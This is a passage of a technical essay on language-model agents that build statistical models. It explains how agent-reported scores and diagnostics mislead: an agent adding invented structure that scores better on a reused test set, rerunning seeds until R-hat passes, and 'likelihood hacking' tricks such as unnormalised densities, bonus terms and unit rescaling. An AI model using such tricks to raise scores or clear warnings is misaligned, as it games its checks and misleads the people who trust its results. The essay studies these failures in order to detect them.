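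A model with an inflated score can still predict well. In another simulation, McLatchie and Vehtari played the builder's role by choosing among up to 100 one-predictor models fitted to 100 data points. The selected model's score was badly inflated unless the real effect was fairly strong, but the model predicted almost as well as the best one available. They credit Cawley and Talbot (2010) with a similar point, that the bias often does little harm when one candidate is far ahead or the priors constrain the models. They also cite Piironen and Vehtari (2017), who observed that selection can be safe even when the scores are biased. If every model's score is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but noise in the scores can change it.

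So a builder's reported score can be wrong while its choice of model is fine. Adding structure because of noise is a more serious problem, and AutoStan provides some examples.

### What AutoStan's revisions were worth

Dürr ran AutoStan six times, using Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. Five runs used simulated data with uninformative variable names, so Dürr knew the true process but the agent did not. Each run scored between 4 and 15 programs on one fixed test set, for a total of 63.

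The simplest process had 20 groups, each with its own mean, and normal noise with the same spread everywhere. In the larger version, the agent had 800 training points and Dürr kept 200 for the test. The agent wrote the right model on its first attempt, with an NLPD of 1.4036, slightly better than the oracle's 1.4039. It then made four changes that each lowered the NLPD slightly: a different coding of the same group means, a separate noise level for each group, heavy-tailed instead of normal noise, and tighter priors. The final score was 1.4014.

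A second process gave each of 15 groups its own straight line, with 300 training points and 75 test points. The oracle NLPD was 1.2627. A model with one line for all groups scored 1.8178, and a model with separate lines scored 1.3091. Over the next nine attempts, the agent added curvature for each group and then replaced it with lines that bend at zero, which lowered the NLPD to 1.2738 even though the true lines are straight.

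The third process was harder, with a wave-shaped trend, uneven noise and about 6% extreme outliers in the training data. In the larger version, the agent had 500 training points and lowered the NLPD from 2.1589 to 1.2256 over eleven revisions. It could not reach the oracle score of 1.1442 because it could not know that the test set had no outliers.

Multiplying each gain by the number of test points shows how much evidence the agent had for it.

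| Process | Revision the agent kept | Gain in units | In the true process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave with outliers | Curved trend and heavy-tailed noise | 168 | Roughly |
| Wave with outliers | Separate component for outliers (two steps) | 10.4 | Yes |
| Wave with outliers | Frequency of the wave estimated, not fixed | 0.2 | Yes |
| Separate lines | A line for each group | 38 | Yes |
| Separate lines | Curvature for each group | 1.1 | No |
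| Separate lines | A bend at zero in place of the curvature | 0.8 | No |
| Group means | A noise level for each group | 0.2 | No |
| Group means | Heavy-tailed noise | 0.1 | No |

The large score gains all came from real structure, but gains below about one unit did not distinguish real structure from invented structure. The agent correctly revised the model to estimate the wave's frequency and recovered a value close to the true one, but this improved the score less than adding the bend that did not exist.

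Dürr reads the results similarly. He calls the win over the oracle "not statistically meaningful" and attributes it to mild overfitting of the test set, and he describes the bend as another instance of overfitting. He suggests cross-validation or occasionally changing the test set, which would require more computation.

The win over the oracle is the weaker of the two examples. Estimating 20 group means from 800 points should raise a correct model's NLPD by about 0.012 relative to the oracle's, give or take 0.011 on a test set of this size. The first model matched the oracle before any revisions, so the test set was already favorable to it. The revisions improved NLPD by only 0.0022, or less than half a unit summed over the test set.

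With the separate lines, the correct model scored 0.046 worse than the oracle. Estimating 30 coefficients from 300 points should worsen the score by about 0.05, so the gap was roughly what a correct model should show. Later revisions removed three quarters of that gap, mostly by adding structure that the true process lacks. The final model still scored below the oracle, so a score below the oracle's is no evidence that a builder hasn't used the test set to guide revisions. The total gain after the first correct model was 2.6 units, which noise could easily produce. A fresh simulated test set would show how much of the gain was real, but Dürr doesn't report one.

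The agent also ran what Dürr calls a principled ablation. It switched the heavy-tailed noise back to normal noise, saw the NLPD rise by 0.002, and took this as confirmation that heavy tails helped, although the true noise was normal. The ablation used the same 200 test points that had originally favored heavy tails, so it mostly repeated the earlier result. A reader who saw only the agent's log would probably find the model more convincing because of the ablation.

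With real data, there is no oracle that could reveal a problem. In the sixth run, the agent modelled German football results with 207 matches for training and 99 for testing. The last revision it kept gave each team its own home advantage and lowered the NLPD by 0.0028, which is less than one unit in total over the test set, even if each team's goals count as a separate test point. Dürr then uses the fitted model to report that Dortmund, Freiburg and Bayern benefit most from playing at home, while Heidenheim and St. Pauli do not benefit. Those differences may be real, but the test score gives almost no support for modelling them.

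When Dürr presented AutoStan on the forum for Stan users, a respondent named Aki warned that models built fully automatically overfit and become hard to explain when their components are poorly informed. Aki added that these problems had been obvious years earlier in the Automatic Statistician, which predates language models. Dürr replied that the held-out NLPD might handle overfitting to some degree and that explaining the models was the harder problem. His results fit this reply fairly well. The score prevented large mistakes and the agent rejected many needless complications, but small ones still got through.

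### AgentBayes and the case for having no held-out data

Farhang and colleagues, whose AgentBayes picks the model with the highest LOO score, argue that LOO needs no held-out split because it is already an out-of-sample measure. That is right for a single model written in advance. But LOO removes each scored point only from the fit, not from the design of the model. If the agent has looked at all the data, noticed a pattern and written a component for it, it has designed that component partly from the points the component is then scored on predicting. Choosing the highest of many LOO scores also adds the bias derived above.

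Farhang and colleagues compared the chosen models with expert-written ones on five data sets.

| Data set | Expert ELPD | AgentBayes ELPD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight Schools | −30.70 | −30.51 | +0.19 |
| Surgical | −40.29 | −38.49 | +1.80 |
| Dugongs | 22.52 | 24.90 | +2.38 |
| Peregrine | −142.19 | −148.23 | −6.04 |
| Radon | −17,020.07 | −16,285.98 | +734.09 |

They count this as beating the expert on four data sets out of five. They give no standard errors, but some can be bounded. The radon data cover 12,573 houses. Even if the difference between the two models' log scores had a standard deviation of 1 per house, which would be a lot, the standard error of the total difference would be 112 units. The gain is more than six times that, far more than a search over any plausible number of candidates could produce by luck.

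There is also evidence for the improvement that anyone can confirm without looking at a predictive score. The agent noticed that about 2% of houses had a floor number of 9, evidently a code for something else, which the expert model treated as a ninth floor. It also found that uranium levels varied within counties, although geologically they should be constant. Farhang and colleagues traced this to counties in different states that had been merged because they shared a name, which affected 28% of the observations.

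Discoveries like these seem to explain only part of the radon gain, though Farhang and colleagues say they drive it. In their ablation, the system without the Interactor, the agent that explores the data, found neither fault and still beat the expert by 448 units. The Interactor accounted for the remaining 286 units of the gain.

Eight Schools has only eight observations, and a lead of 0.19 units would mean nothing even for two models fixed in advance. The leads on Surgical, which has twelve hospitals, and on Dugongs are also under four units, and they belong to the best candidates from several rounds. These results could reflect real improvement or none. Overall, the results can fairly be summarized as one clear win, one apparent loss and three results too close to call.

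In 71% of cases, the highest-scoring model came from the final iteration. If every candidate had been equally good, the highest score would have been equally likely to come from any round. The pattern is therefore some evidence that the search did more than select models that scored well by chance. But scores can also rise because each revision fits the same data a little more closely, and LOO scores from the search can't distinguish this from real improvement.

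LOO totals are also comparable only if every program scores the same observations in the same units. One program might model radon as recorded while another first divides it by its standard deviation, a routine step that often helps a sampler. If the standard deviation is 2, every log density in the second program rises by log 2, or 0.69, though the predictions are no better. Across 12,573 houses, a rescaling of only 6% would raise the total by as much as the whole radon gain. Dropping awkward rows would distort the comparison too. Farhang and colleagues describe no rule or test that keeps the scores comparable across candidates, and AutoStan has a related weakness because each program reports its own log densities. There is no sign that this happened in either system, but checking that each candidate scores the same observations on the original scale would take very little work.

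### Selection gaps in machine-learning agents

The largest measurements come from agents that build predictive models of all kinds, most of which involve no posterior or probabilistic program. These agents search in the same way, by writing a model, scoring it on validation data, revising it, and submitting the best version. MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle data-science competitions, then scores the submission on a hidden test set to measure how well the agent chose.

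*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) combined better search strategies with better ways of revising code, which raised the share of medal-winning attempts on an easier subset of MLE-bench from 39.6% to 47.7%. The study also measured the effect of submitting the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score. According to *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), this raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points, so the agents had often built a medal-winning model but submitted a different one. Choosing better could therefore add at least as much as all the improvements to the search did.

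No real method could capture all of it, though. Picking the model with the best test score also selects for favorable noise, because the same score determines the medal. Even a judge who knew each model's true quality would do somewhat worse than this oracle.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues first reproduced a pattern that earlier work had attributed to overfitting, in which the submitted models improved for a while and then got worse as the search continued. In that set-up, each agent divided its own data and reported its own scores. AIRA2 replaced this with a fixed split. Agents trained models on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scored every candidate on a hidden 10% to guide the search, and scores on the remaining 10% determined the final choice.

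Hambardzumyan and colleagues measure performance as a percentile on the human leaderboard. With the new protocol, AIRA2 kept improving for all 72 hours, reaching 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. Without it, AIRA2 scored 56.8 and 56.3. The gains they report in the text are slightly smaller than these figures imply, at 13.0 and 18.4 points. The chosen submissions still scored about four points below the best ones available.

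The protocol changed several things together, so the overall gain doesn't show which mattered. But choosing the final model on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched 10%. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation, not from memorizing the validation data. Lucky splits had made some models look good, and bugs had occasionally produced perfect scores. The researchers add that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

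This conclusion fits the derivation above. When each candidate has its own validation split, σ is large because an easy split helps only the candidate scored on it. Scoring all candidates on the same split cancels that part of the noise. The remaining noise comes from the particular points in the split, and it was small in these experiments.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found a similar pattern when they compared ways of organising an agent's work over 24 hours. They measured the selection gap, which is the difference in leaderboard percentile between the submission with the best test score and the one the agent chose. The gap was 1.9 points for one long session and 6.8 points for many independent attempts, each with its own validation split. The best submissions from the two methods were almost equally good, at about the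 71st percentile, but the final choice from the long session ranked five points higher because the agent selected better there.

They then tried three ways to shrink the gap for independent attempts, with a 12-hour limit.

| Method | Chosen submission | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict validation rules in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Hidden validation data | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
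| Shared starting code and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

The shared starting point reduced the gap most, but by making the best submission worse. The chosen submissions were about equally good under all four methods, and Brilliantov and colleagues caution that they had too few runs for strong conclusions. They suspect that the gap depends more on how many different validation methods are in the pool than on the number of submissions, but they did not test this. A small selection gap is of little use as a goal in itself, because a builder can achieve it by producing candidates of similar quality.

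The hidden split came with a large gain in AIRA2 but no gain here. The results don't really conflict, because the baselines were different and holding back labels leaves less data for training. They suggest that the benefit depends on how bad the agent's own validation was to begin with.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 scored steps per run and a test set that the agents never saw. On a common scale, the agents improved test results by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, and the gap between validation and test improvement averaged 0.025 to 0.045. Most of the validation improvement therefore carried over to new data. The gap measure ignores direction, so it includes ordinary noise as well as inflated scores. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why such gaps stay small.

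These results count against the strongest form of the Goodhart worry, in which a few dozen revisions would make validation scores useless. But they apply imperfectly to statistical modelling. Kaggle competitions often supply thousands of labelled examples, while several of the data sets given to AgentBayes have a few dozen at most. The benchmarks also measure only prediction. A model that adds a bend to a straight-line relationship may predict almost as well as the correct model and still give the wrong answer to a scientific question.

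### Averaging, correction and nested cross-validation

A builder does not have to choose one model. It can combine the predictions of several:

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(ỹ | y)

In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight wₖ is proportional to its prior probability times its marginal likelihood. A version that takes less computation makes the weight proportional to e raised to the power of the LOO score. AutoStan's bent model led its predecessor by 0.8 units on the test score. If we treat that lead as a difference in LOO scores, the bent model would get 69% of the weight and the predecessor, which AutoStan discarded, would get 31%. A lead of four units would give the leading model 98%, which is one reason to treat four as a threshold.

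In Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025), as Dürr describes it, a language model writes many candidate programs from an informal description of the problem, and the system averages their predictions. No program is a revision of an earlier one, so scores never guide the writing. This prevents small lucky gains from accumulating over successive revisions, but it also prevents the builder from learning from its failures.

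Averaging also reduces the effect of selection without removing it. If the 20 equally good models from the earlier example, with noise of 2.8 units, had scores spread as one would expect, the model with the luckiest score would still get about 63% of the weight. McLatchie and Vehtari note that Bayesian model averaging can go wrong when none of the candidates is true, and point to stacking, which chooses the weights so that the combined prediction does best in cross-validation. But stacking still uses the data that shaped the candidates. A scientist who wants to know whether the lines bend also may not be satisfied with a mixture of straight and bent ones.

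The order-statistic correction would suit an automated builder because it needs almost no extra computing. However, it needs the score of every candidate, including the rejected ones, and published results often give only the winner's. It also assumes that the candidates are independent, but successive revisions of one program are related. The correction is probably most useful to a builder as a warning. If the best gain is smaller than luck alone would be expected to produce, the builder has no good reason to prefer the new model. McLatchie and Vehtari found that priors which shrink irrelevant coefficients also reduced the bias, before any correction, by making the candidates' predictions more alike.

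Nested cross-validation evaluates the whole search procedure. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, sets one aside, runs the entire search on the other nine, and scores the winner on the part set aside. It then repeats this for each of the other parts. Selection doesn't bias these scores because each winner is scored on data its search never used.

For a language-model builder, this means ten complete runs, each starting with no memory of the others. AutoStan's longest search scored 15 programs, and some programs took as long as 50 minutes, so ten such searches could take up to 125 hours on the laptop that Dürr used. They would take far less time on smaller data sets, where selection noise is worst. The ten runs may also end with ten different models. Their average score then measures how well the builder tends to do on data of this kind, but not whether the model it finally delivers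 is one of its better ones.

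## Convergence diagnostics that pass without a correct fit

Predictive checks and log scores depend on a sampler's draws, so neither means much if the draws misrepresent the posterior. Convergence diagnostics are meant to detect this. When one raises a warning, a builder can repair the sampling, or it can change the model or the procedure until the warning goes away.

### How a sampler explores a posterior

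A posterior over several parameters rarely has a form that software can draw from directly. But for any particular parameter values, a program can multiply the prior by the likelihood, which gives the posterior density up to an unknown constant. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler needs nothing more. The simplest version works like this:

1. Start at some set of parameter values.
2. Propose a small random move.
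3. If the density is higher at the new point, go there. If it is only a fraction r of the current density, go there with probability r and otherwise stay.
4. Record the position and repeat thousands of times.

The unknown constant cancels because the sampler uses only the ratio of two densities. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability, but a real run may be far too short for that. If two regions of high density have almost no density between them, a chain that starts in one may never reach the other.

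Stan and PyMC normally use a faster method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the chain's position as a ball rolling over a surface whose valleys are regions of high density and approximates the ball's path in short steps. Where the surface curves too sharply for the step size, the approximation becomes very inaccurate and the software records a divergence.

### R-hat, effective sample size and divergences

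The current version of R-hat comes from Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*. Suppose there are M chains with N draws each. For one parameter, let W be the average variance within a chain and B be N times the variance of the chains' means. Then

R-hat = √(V / W), where V = ((N − 1)/N) · W + B/N

If the chains cover the same region, their means nearly agree, so V is close to W and R-hat is close to 1. V is larger when the chains cover different regions. The software first cuts every chain in half, so if a chain drifts during the run, its two halves will differ.

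This formula alone can miss a chain that has the right mean but too little spread, and it can fail when the posterior has very heavy tails. Vehtari and colleagues therefore replace each draw with its rank among all the draws and convert the ranks to a normal scale. They compute R-hat on those values, repeat the calculation for each draw's distance from the median, and report the larger result. They recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and using the draws only if R-hat is below 1.01. An older threshold of 1.1 was too lenient because R-hat can fall below it well before the chains converge.

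The effective sample size falls as successive draws become more alike. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart,

effective sample size = MN / (1 + 2 Σₜ ρₜ)

If 4,000 draws have a correlation of 0.9 between successive draws, and the correlation decays geometrically with lag, the effective sample size is about 210. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least 400, and also compute a separate effective sample size for the tails.

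| Diagnostic | Fault it detects | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| R-hat | Chains that disagree in location or spread | A region that no chain reached; a coding error that sends every chain to the same wrong distribution |
| Effective sample size | Draws too correlated for stable estimates | The same two faults |
| Divergences | Regions that curve too sharply for the step size | A separate region that the chains never approach |

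None of the three sampler diagnostics compares the model with the data, so on their own they flagged only 6% of the faulty programs in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. Most of the flagged programs had posteriors that were hard to sample.

### Revisions that clear a warning

A standard example of a real repair uses data on coaching programmes at eight schools. The model assumes that each school's effect, θⱼ, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. When τ is small, all eight effects must lie close to μ, so the posterior narrows like the neck of a funnel. Sampler steps that suit the wide part are too long for the neck. Vehtari and colleagues fitted this version with cautious settings and still got many divergences. The effective sample size for τ was 67, and the sampler barely explored its smallest values.

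They then wrote each effect as θⱼ = μ + τzⱼ, where zⱼ has a standard normal distribution. This gives θⱼ the same distribution as before, so the model and its posterior don't change. But the sampler now samples zⱼ instead of θⱼ, which removes the funnel. The divergences disappeared, every R-hat fell below 1.01 and every effective sample size exceeded 400.

A builder could also have removed the divergences with a prior that rules out small values of τ, which cuts off the neck of the funnel. But a small τ means that coaching works about equally well at every school, and the new model would exclude that possibility regardless of the data. Narrowing a prior can be sensible when the old one allowed absurd values, but the reason has to come from knowledge of schools and coaching.

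| Revision | What it changes | How to find out whether it hid a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reparameterise | The coordinates | Compare the two densities at matching points, after correcting for the change of variables; they should differ only by a constant factor |
| Narrow a prior | The model | Move the new limit and see whether the conclusions move with it |
| Fix a parameter | The model, and the list of parameters under diagnosis | Refit with several fixed values |
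| Start all chains close together | The power of R-hat | Restart from widely spread points |
| Rerun with new seeds | Which chains count | Pool the chains from every attempt |

The first test is easy to automate. For the others, a reviewer needs to know what the builder did, and a final program with clean diagnostics doesn't show that. *Supporting Bayesian modelling workflows with iterative filtering for multiverse analysis* (Riha, Siccha and colleagues, 2024) proposes a workflow that would help. The analyst sets out many candidate models openly, then filters them by predictive ability and by checks on the computation. When a candidate has computational problems, the workflow distinguishes changes to the computation from changes to the model. An automated builder could label each revision the same way.

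### Rerunning until the chains agree

Suppose a posterior has two well-separated peaks, or modes. Each chain ends up in the first with probability 0.7 and in the second with probability 0.3, and never crosses between them. With four chains, the probability that all of them land in the same mode is

0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.25

If all four chains land in the same mode, R-hat is about 1.00. If one chain lands in a different mode from the other three, the current R-hat is about 1.53, and if they split two and two, it is about 1.73. The diagnostic therefore works well on any single run that finds both modes.

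If the builder reruns the same program with new seeds whenever R-hat fails, and each run has a 25% chance of passing, the probability of at least one pass in ten tries is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The effective sample size and the divergence count can look fine too. The final posterior then contains only one mode, and its intervals will be too narrow. That mode may hold less probability than the one the chains missed, because where chains settle also depends on their starting points and the shape of the surface.

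Rerunning until the chains agree selects for luck, just as picking the best of many scores does. Using more chains makes a lucky pass less likely but doesn't solve the problem. Eight chains all agree only about 6% of the time, but ten tries would still produce a pass 45% of the time. A better rule is that reruns can add chains but never replace them. Ten attempts with four chains each give forty chains, of which about twelve should be in the second mode, and R-hat computed on all forty would clearly fail.

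Sometimes a stray chain is stuck in a region with negligible posterior probability, and leaving it out does no harm. To check this, the builder should estimate how much probability each region holds instead of assuming that the region with the most chains holds most of it.

Starting every chain from the previous model's best estimate would hide the second mode on the first attempt. A builder might do this just to save computing time.

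### AutoStan's outlier model

A case from AutoStan is harder to judge than these examples. On Dürr's simulated wave with outliers, the agent wrote a model with two kinds of point:

y ~ (1 − π) · Normal(μ(x), σ(x)) + π · Normal(μ(x), σ_out)

Most points have ordinary noise, whose size σ(x) varies along the curve. A share π are outliers with a much larger standard deviation, σ_out.

In its eighth revision, the agent estimated σ_out along with the other parameters. In the ninth, it fixed σ_out at 10 after inspecting the data, and the NLPD fell from 1.2635 to 1.2325. In the tenth, it estimated σ_out again with a different prior. R-hat was 1.52 and the NLPD rose to 1.3529, so the agent set σ_out back to 10 and kept that value to the end.

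Dürr attributes the high R-hat to label switching. The model doesn't specify which component is for outliers, so the sampler can use σ_out for the ordinary points and σ(x) for the outliers. The value of 1.52 is close to what the current R-hat would give if one of four chains had settled in a separate mode.

The second mode was probably a distinct and poorer explanation of the data, although Dürr describes the two labellings as equivalent. Only σ(x) can vary along the curve, so the swapped version, which uses σ_out for the ordinary points, has to give them all the same noise level, which is wrong for these data. The NLPD also became much worse, whereas equivalent labellings would have made identical predictions.

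If so, holding σ_out fixed was mostly a repair as far as prediction is concerned. It kept the sampler away from the poorer explanation, and the estimated share of outliers moved from about 10% to the correct value of about 6%. However, it also changed the model, which now treats the outlier scale as known exactly even though its value came from the same data that the program then fitted.

Dürr accepts that using the data to set priors in this way mixes up prior and likelihood, but defends it when prediction is the goal, because the held-out test set still gives a fair evaluation. That defence is weak here because the test set contains no outliers, so the score provides very little information about σ_out. A fixed value of 30 would probably have scored nearly as well. The agent's choice was reasonable, since the true outliers were shifted by 10 to 15 units, which corresponds to a scale of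 about 12.6.

The agent had better options than fixing σ_out. It could have estimated σ_out while requiring it to be larger than σ(x) everywhere, which would have ruled out the swapped labelling and left the outlier scale uncertain. It could have limited π to less than one half, since outliers are by definition a minority, or based a prior for σ_out on knowledge of how such errors arise. If it had to fix the value, it could have refitted the model at 5, 10 and 20 to see whether the curve changed. The first option seems best because it assumes only what the word "outlier" already implies.

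The other two sampling failures that Dürr reports, with 15 and 282 divergences, also came with a worse NLPD, so the agent never had to choose between a better score and a sound fit.

Xu and colleagues left finite mixtures out of their main results because the sampler failed to converge even on the correct programs. A builder that has to clear every warning may therefore replace a correct mixture model with a simpler model that samples easily. This is a prediction, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

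### Simulation-based calibration

Another way to test the computation is to fit simulated data, for which the true parameter values are known. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from those values.
3. Fit the program to the simulated data and take M nearly independent posterior draws.
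4. Choose a test quantity, such as one of the parameters, and count how many draws give a lower value than the true parameters do. This count is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and check that every rank from 0 to M is about equally common.

If the fit is correct, the true value behaves like another posterior draw, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the draws.

Calibration can detect a builder that reruns until R-hat passes, if the reruns are part of the procedure being tested. Suppose the simulated data sets produce the same two modes as before, with posterior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The chains that pass will have found only one mode, and in about 31% of simulations the true value will be in the other. With 100 draws per fit, the true value's rank will then be 0 or 100. A correct fit would produce ranks that extreme in only about 2% of simulations.

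How much the procedure detects depends heavily on the test quantity. Suppose a coding error makes a program ignore the data and return the prior as its posterior. The true value and all the draws come from the same prior, so the ranks are uniform and every parameter passes. Modrák and colleagues showed that calibration can detect this fault, which many researchers had thought impossible, if the test quantity also depends on the data. When they used the joint likelihood, the probability of the whole simulated data set at given parameter values, large discrepancies appeared after a few simulations.

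Smaller faults took more simulations to detect. When the program ignored one data point out of three, the joint likelihood revealed the fault reliably after about 20 simulations. When it ignored one point out of twenty, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the ignored point revealed the fault fairly quickly. In a case based on a question from the Stan forum, the program had a wrong exponent in a change of variables. The joint likelihood was slow to reveal this error, while one of the parameters and the prior density revealed it sooner.

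Modrák and colleagues prove that every wrong posterior fails for at least one quantity that depends on the data, but the quantity they construct requires knowing the correct posterior. In practice, they recommend testing each parameter, the joint likelihood and a few quantities that matter for the analysis.

Even a perfect calibration result doesn't show whether a program fits real data. A Poisson program can be perfectly calibrated on Poisson data and still be wrong for a library whose members differ. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, calibration alone flagged 5% of the faulty programs and 5% of the correct ones, so it did not help find misspecified models. Another risk with an automated builder is that the same language model may write both the simulator and the fitted program that calibration compares. If it writes both from the same misunderstanding, they will agree.

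Where a trusted sampler already exists, comparing results with it directly is simpler. *AI4BayesCode* (2026) describes a system that turns written model descriptions into samplers. Its evaluation generated five samplers for each of 16 models, ran each on 20 simulated data sets and compared the results with reference chains. For most models, the typical worst R-hat was below 1.01. Comparison with the reference chains can also reveal a sampler whose chains all agree on the wrong answer, which R-hat can't detect.

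### Programs selected by their diagnostics

Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, built diagnostics into the search itself. Their system uses small language models, with up to eight billion parameters, to write PyMC programs. Each program gets one point for each of seven checks:

- R-hat of at most 1.05
- an effective sample size of at least 400 in the centre of the posterior
- an effective sample size of at least 100 in the tails
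- no divergences
- adequate movement between energy levels, another diagnostic for Hamiltonian samplers
- a reliable approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation for at least 80% of the data points
- a finite ELPD

A program that scores five points is acceptable. If a program scores lower, the language model rewrites the likelihood or the prior and the system tries again, for up to 100 rounds. The system stops early once it has four acceptable programs, and returns the one with the highest ELPD.

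The filter clearly helps in some cases. On one data set, an unfiltered program had an ELPD of −21.6, better than the expert's −26.5, but the score was meaningless because the sampler had not converged (R-hat was 4.13 and the effective sample size was 4). A search on ELPD alone could have chosen this program.

The pass mark is lenient, though. With one of the language models, the programs for the eight schools problem averaged five points, with 102 divergences and an effective sample size of 219. Kanda and colleagues list the programs' ELPD of −30.68 as a match for the expert's −30.70. The divergences and low effective sample size resemble those of the unrepaired funnel, in which the sampler misses small values of τ, a problem that the ELPD does not reveal.

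The system also has no step for repairing the sampling. Each revision must produce a new likelihood or prior, so the system can reparameterise the same model only by chance. Kanda and colleagues show how far the rewriting can go with three programs for one data set, which gives two counts, C and N, for each of 40 years. The first program predicts C from the year, the second predicts C from a formula that includes C itself, and the third predicts N from the year and C.

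Kanda and colleagues present these as examples of the search exploring different model families, and they don't identify any of the three as a program the system returned. But the first and third answer different questions, so their ELPDs are not comparable. N follows C closely, so an ordinary regression of the third kind scores roughly 30 units higher on these data than one of the first kind. None of the seven checks would detect the change of question, because a program can converge perfectly while answering a different one. Kanda and colleagues acknowledge that they include no posterior predictive checks and that the ELPD only partly reflects whether a model is adequate.

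This system uses the diagnostics only to trigger another attempt and doesn't pass them to the language model, so the model cannot tailor its programs to them. Any false pass would come from selection among repeated attempts. The model also sometimes reintroduces code that the system has already rejected. If it wrote the same program twice, the second fit would amount to a rerun with a new seed.

Dürr, Xu and colleagues, and Kanda and colleagues report no case of a language model deliberately gaming a convergence diagnostic. However, *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* (2026) documents programs that exploit the likelihood score.

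## Programs that inflate their own likelihood score

A log score measures how good a model is only if the program that reports it defines a probability distribution over the possible data. The probabilities then add up to one, so a program can raise the probability of one outcome only by lowering the probability of others. Stan and PyMC don't enforce this constraint, because both let users add any term to the log probability. That is useful to a statistician who knows what the term does, but it gives an automated builder a way to raise its score without improving its model.

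### Why the probabilities have to add up to one

Suppose a program reports the number q(y) for each possible data set y, and the true probability of y is p(y). Let M be the sum of q(y) over every possible data set, or the integral if the data are continuous. The expected log score then splits into two parts:

Σ p(y) log q(y) = Σ p(y) log [q(y) / M] + log M

If a program assigns each outcome y a value q(y), and these values add up to M, its score log q(y) equals log(q(y) / M) + log M. The values q(y) / M add up to one, so the first term is the score of a proper distribution, and its expected value is highest when that distribution is the true one. If M has to be 1, log M is zero and a builder can raise its expected score only by predicting better. If the builder can choose M, it can raise the score by any amount by increasing M.

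For a fair coin, the best expected log score with probabilities that sum to 1 is log 0.5, or −0.693. A program that assigns 0.9 to heads and 0.9 to tails scores −0.105, even though it still treats the two sides as equally likely. The entire gain of 0.588 is log 1.8, and it comes from the two probabilities summing to 1.8 instead of 1.

Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues, in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, give likelihood hacking an exact definition. Let Z(y) be the marginal likelihood that a program reports for data y. The program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for at least one setting of its other inputs (such as the predictors in a regression),

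∫ Z(y) dy ≠ 1

One bad setting is enough to meet the definition, because a builder under pressure to score well could learn to steer towards it. A total below one also counts, so a program can meet the definition without a higher score.

### Four ways to break the sum

The paper's examples start from a valid regression model, which draws a slope β from its prior and scores the response y under a normal distribution centered on βx. Small changes can make the model invalid. Scoring y a second time squares its density. Scoring y under a sum of two normal densities whose weights don't add up to one can also inflate the likelihood, and an unweighted sum doubles it if the two densities are the same. A program can also add a bonus to the log-likelihood, such as log(1 + exp(−10(|β| − 5))), which is close to 50 − 10|β| for ordinary slopes. This bonus doesn't depend on the data, but it raises the total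 probability from 1 to about e⁴⁷.

The effect is easiest to check with one coin flip. Let θ be the unknown probability of heads, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. A program that counts the flip once reports ∫ θ dθ = 1/2 for heads and the same value for tails. If the program counts the flip twice, it reports ∫ θ² dθ = 1/3 for heads and the same value for tails, so the two probabilities add up to 2/3 instead of 1.

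| Program | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Counts the flip twice | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Adds two identical distributions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds a constant bonus of 9.21 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Never scores the flip | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Counting the data twice doubles the log score if the parameters are held fixed, so it raises the score only when the log score is positive. The log of a probability is never positive, so double counting lowers the score for discrete data, even though it also stops the probabilities from summing to one. For continuous data, the score uses the log of a density, which can be positive because a density can exceed one when the predictions are narrow. With normal noise, the average log density is positive when the standard deviation is below about 0.24, a threshold that the data may or may not meet depending on the units. Double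 counting can therefore raise the score for continuous data.

### Changing the units of the response

Suppose a program divides the response by 10 and models the result with a density f. The density of the original response is then f(y/10) / 10. If the program leaves out the final division by 10, its log density rises by log 10, or 2.3, for every data point. Over 200 points the total rises by 461, although the predictions are the same. Rescaling of this kind could distort a comparison of radon models.

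If the program receives y and divides it by 10 itself, its density integrates to 10 rather than 1 over the possible values of each data point, so it meets the definition of likelihood hacking. But a builder could instead rescale the data file before the program reads it. The program would then define a proper distribution over the numbers it received, and inspecting the program alone would not reveal the rescaling. A fair comparison therefore requires a response and units that the builder cannot change.

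Other transformations need a correction that varies from point to point. To compare a model of log y with a model of y, you have to subtract log y from each of the first model's log densities. For responses near 1,000, that subtracts about 6.9 units per point. The correction confuses human analysts too. In *Jacobian correction to likelihood of transformed response*, a thread on the Stan forum, a user working through a textbook example asks where the subtracted log y comes from. The user had read in Vehtari's *Cross-validation FAQ* (2020) that the correction is necessary.

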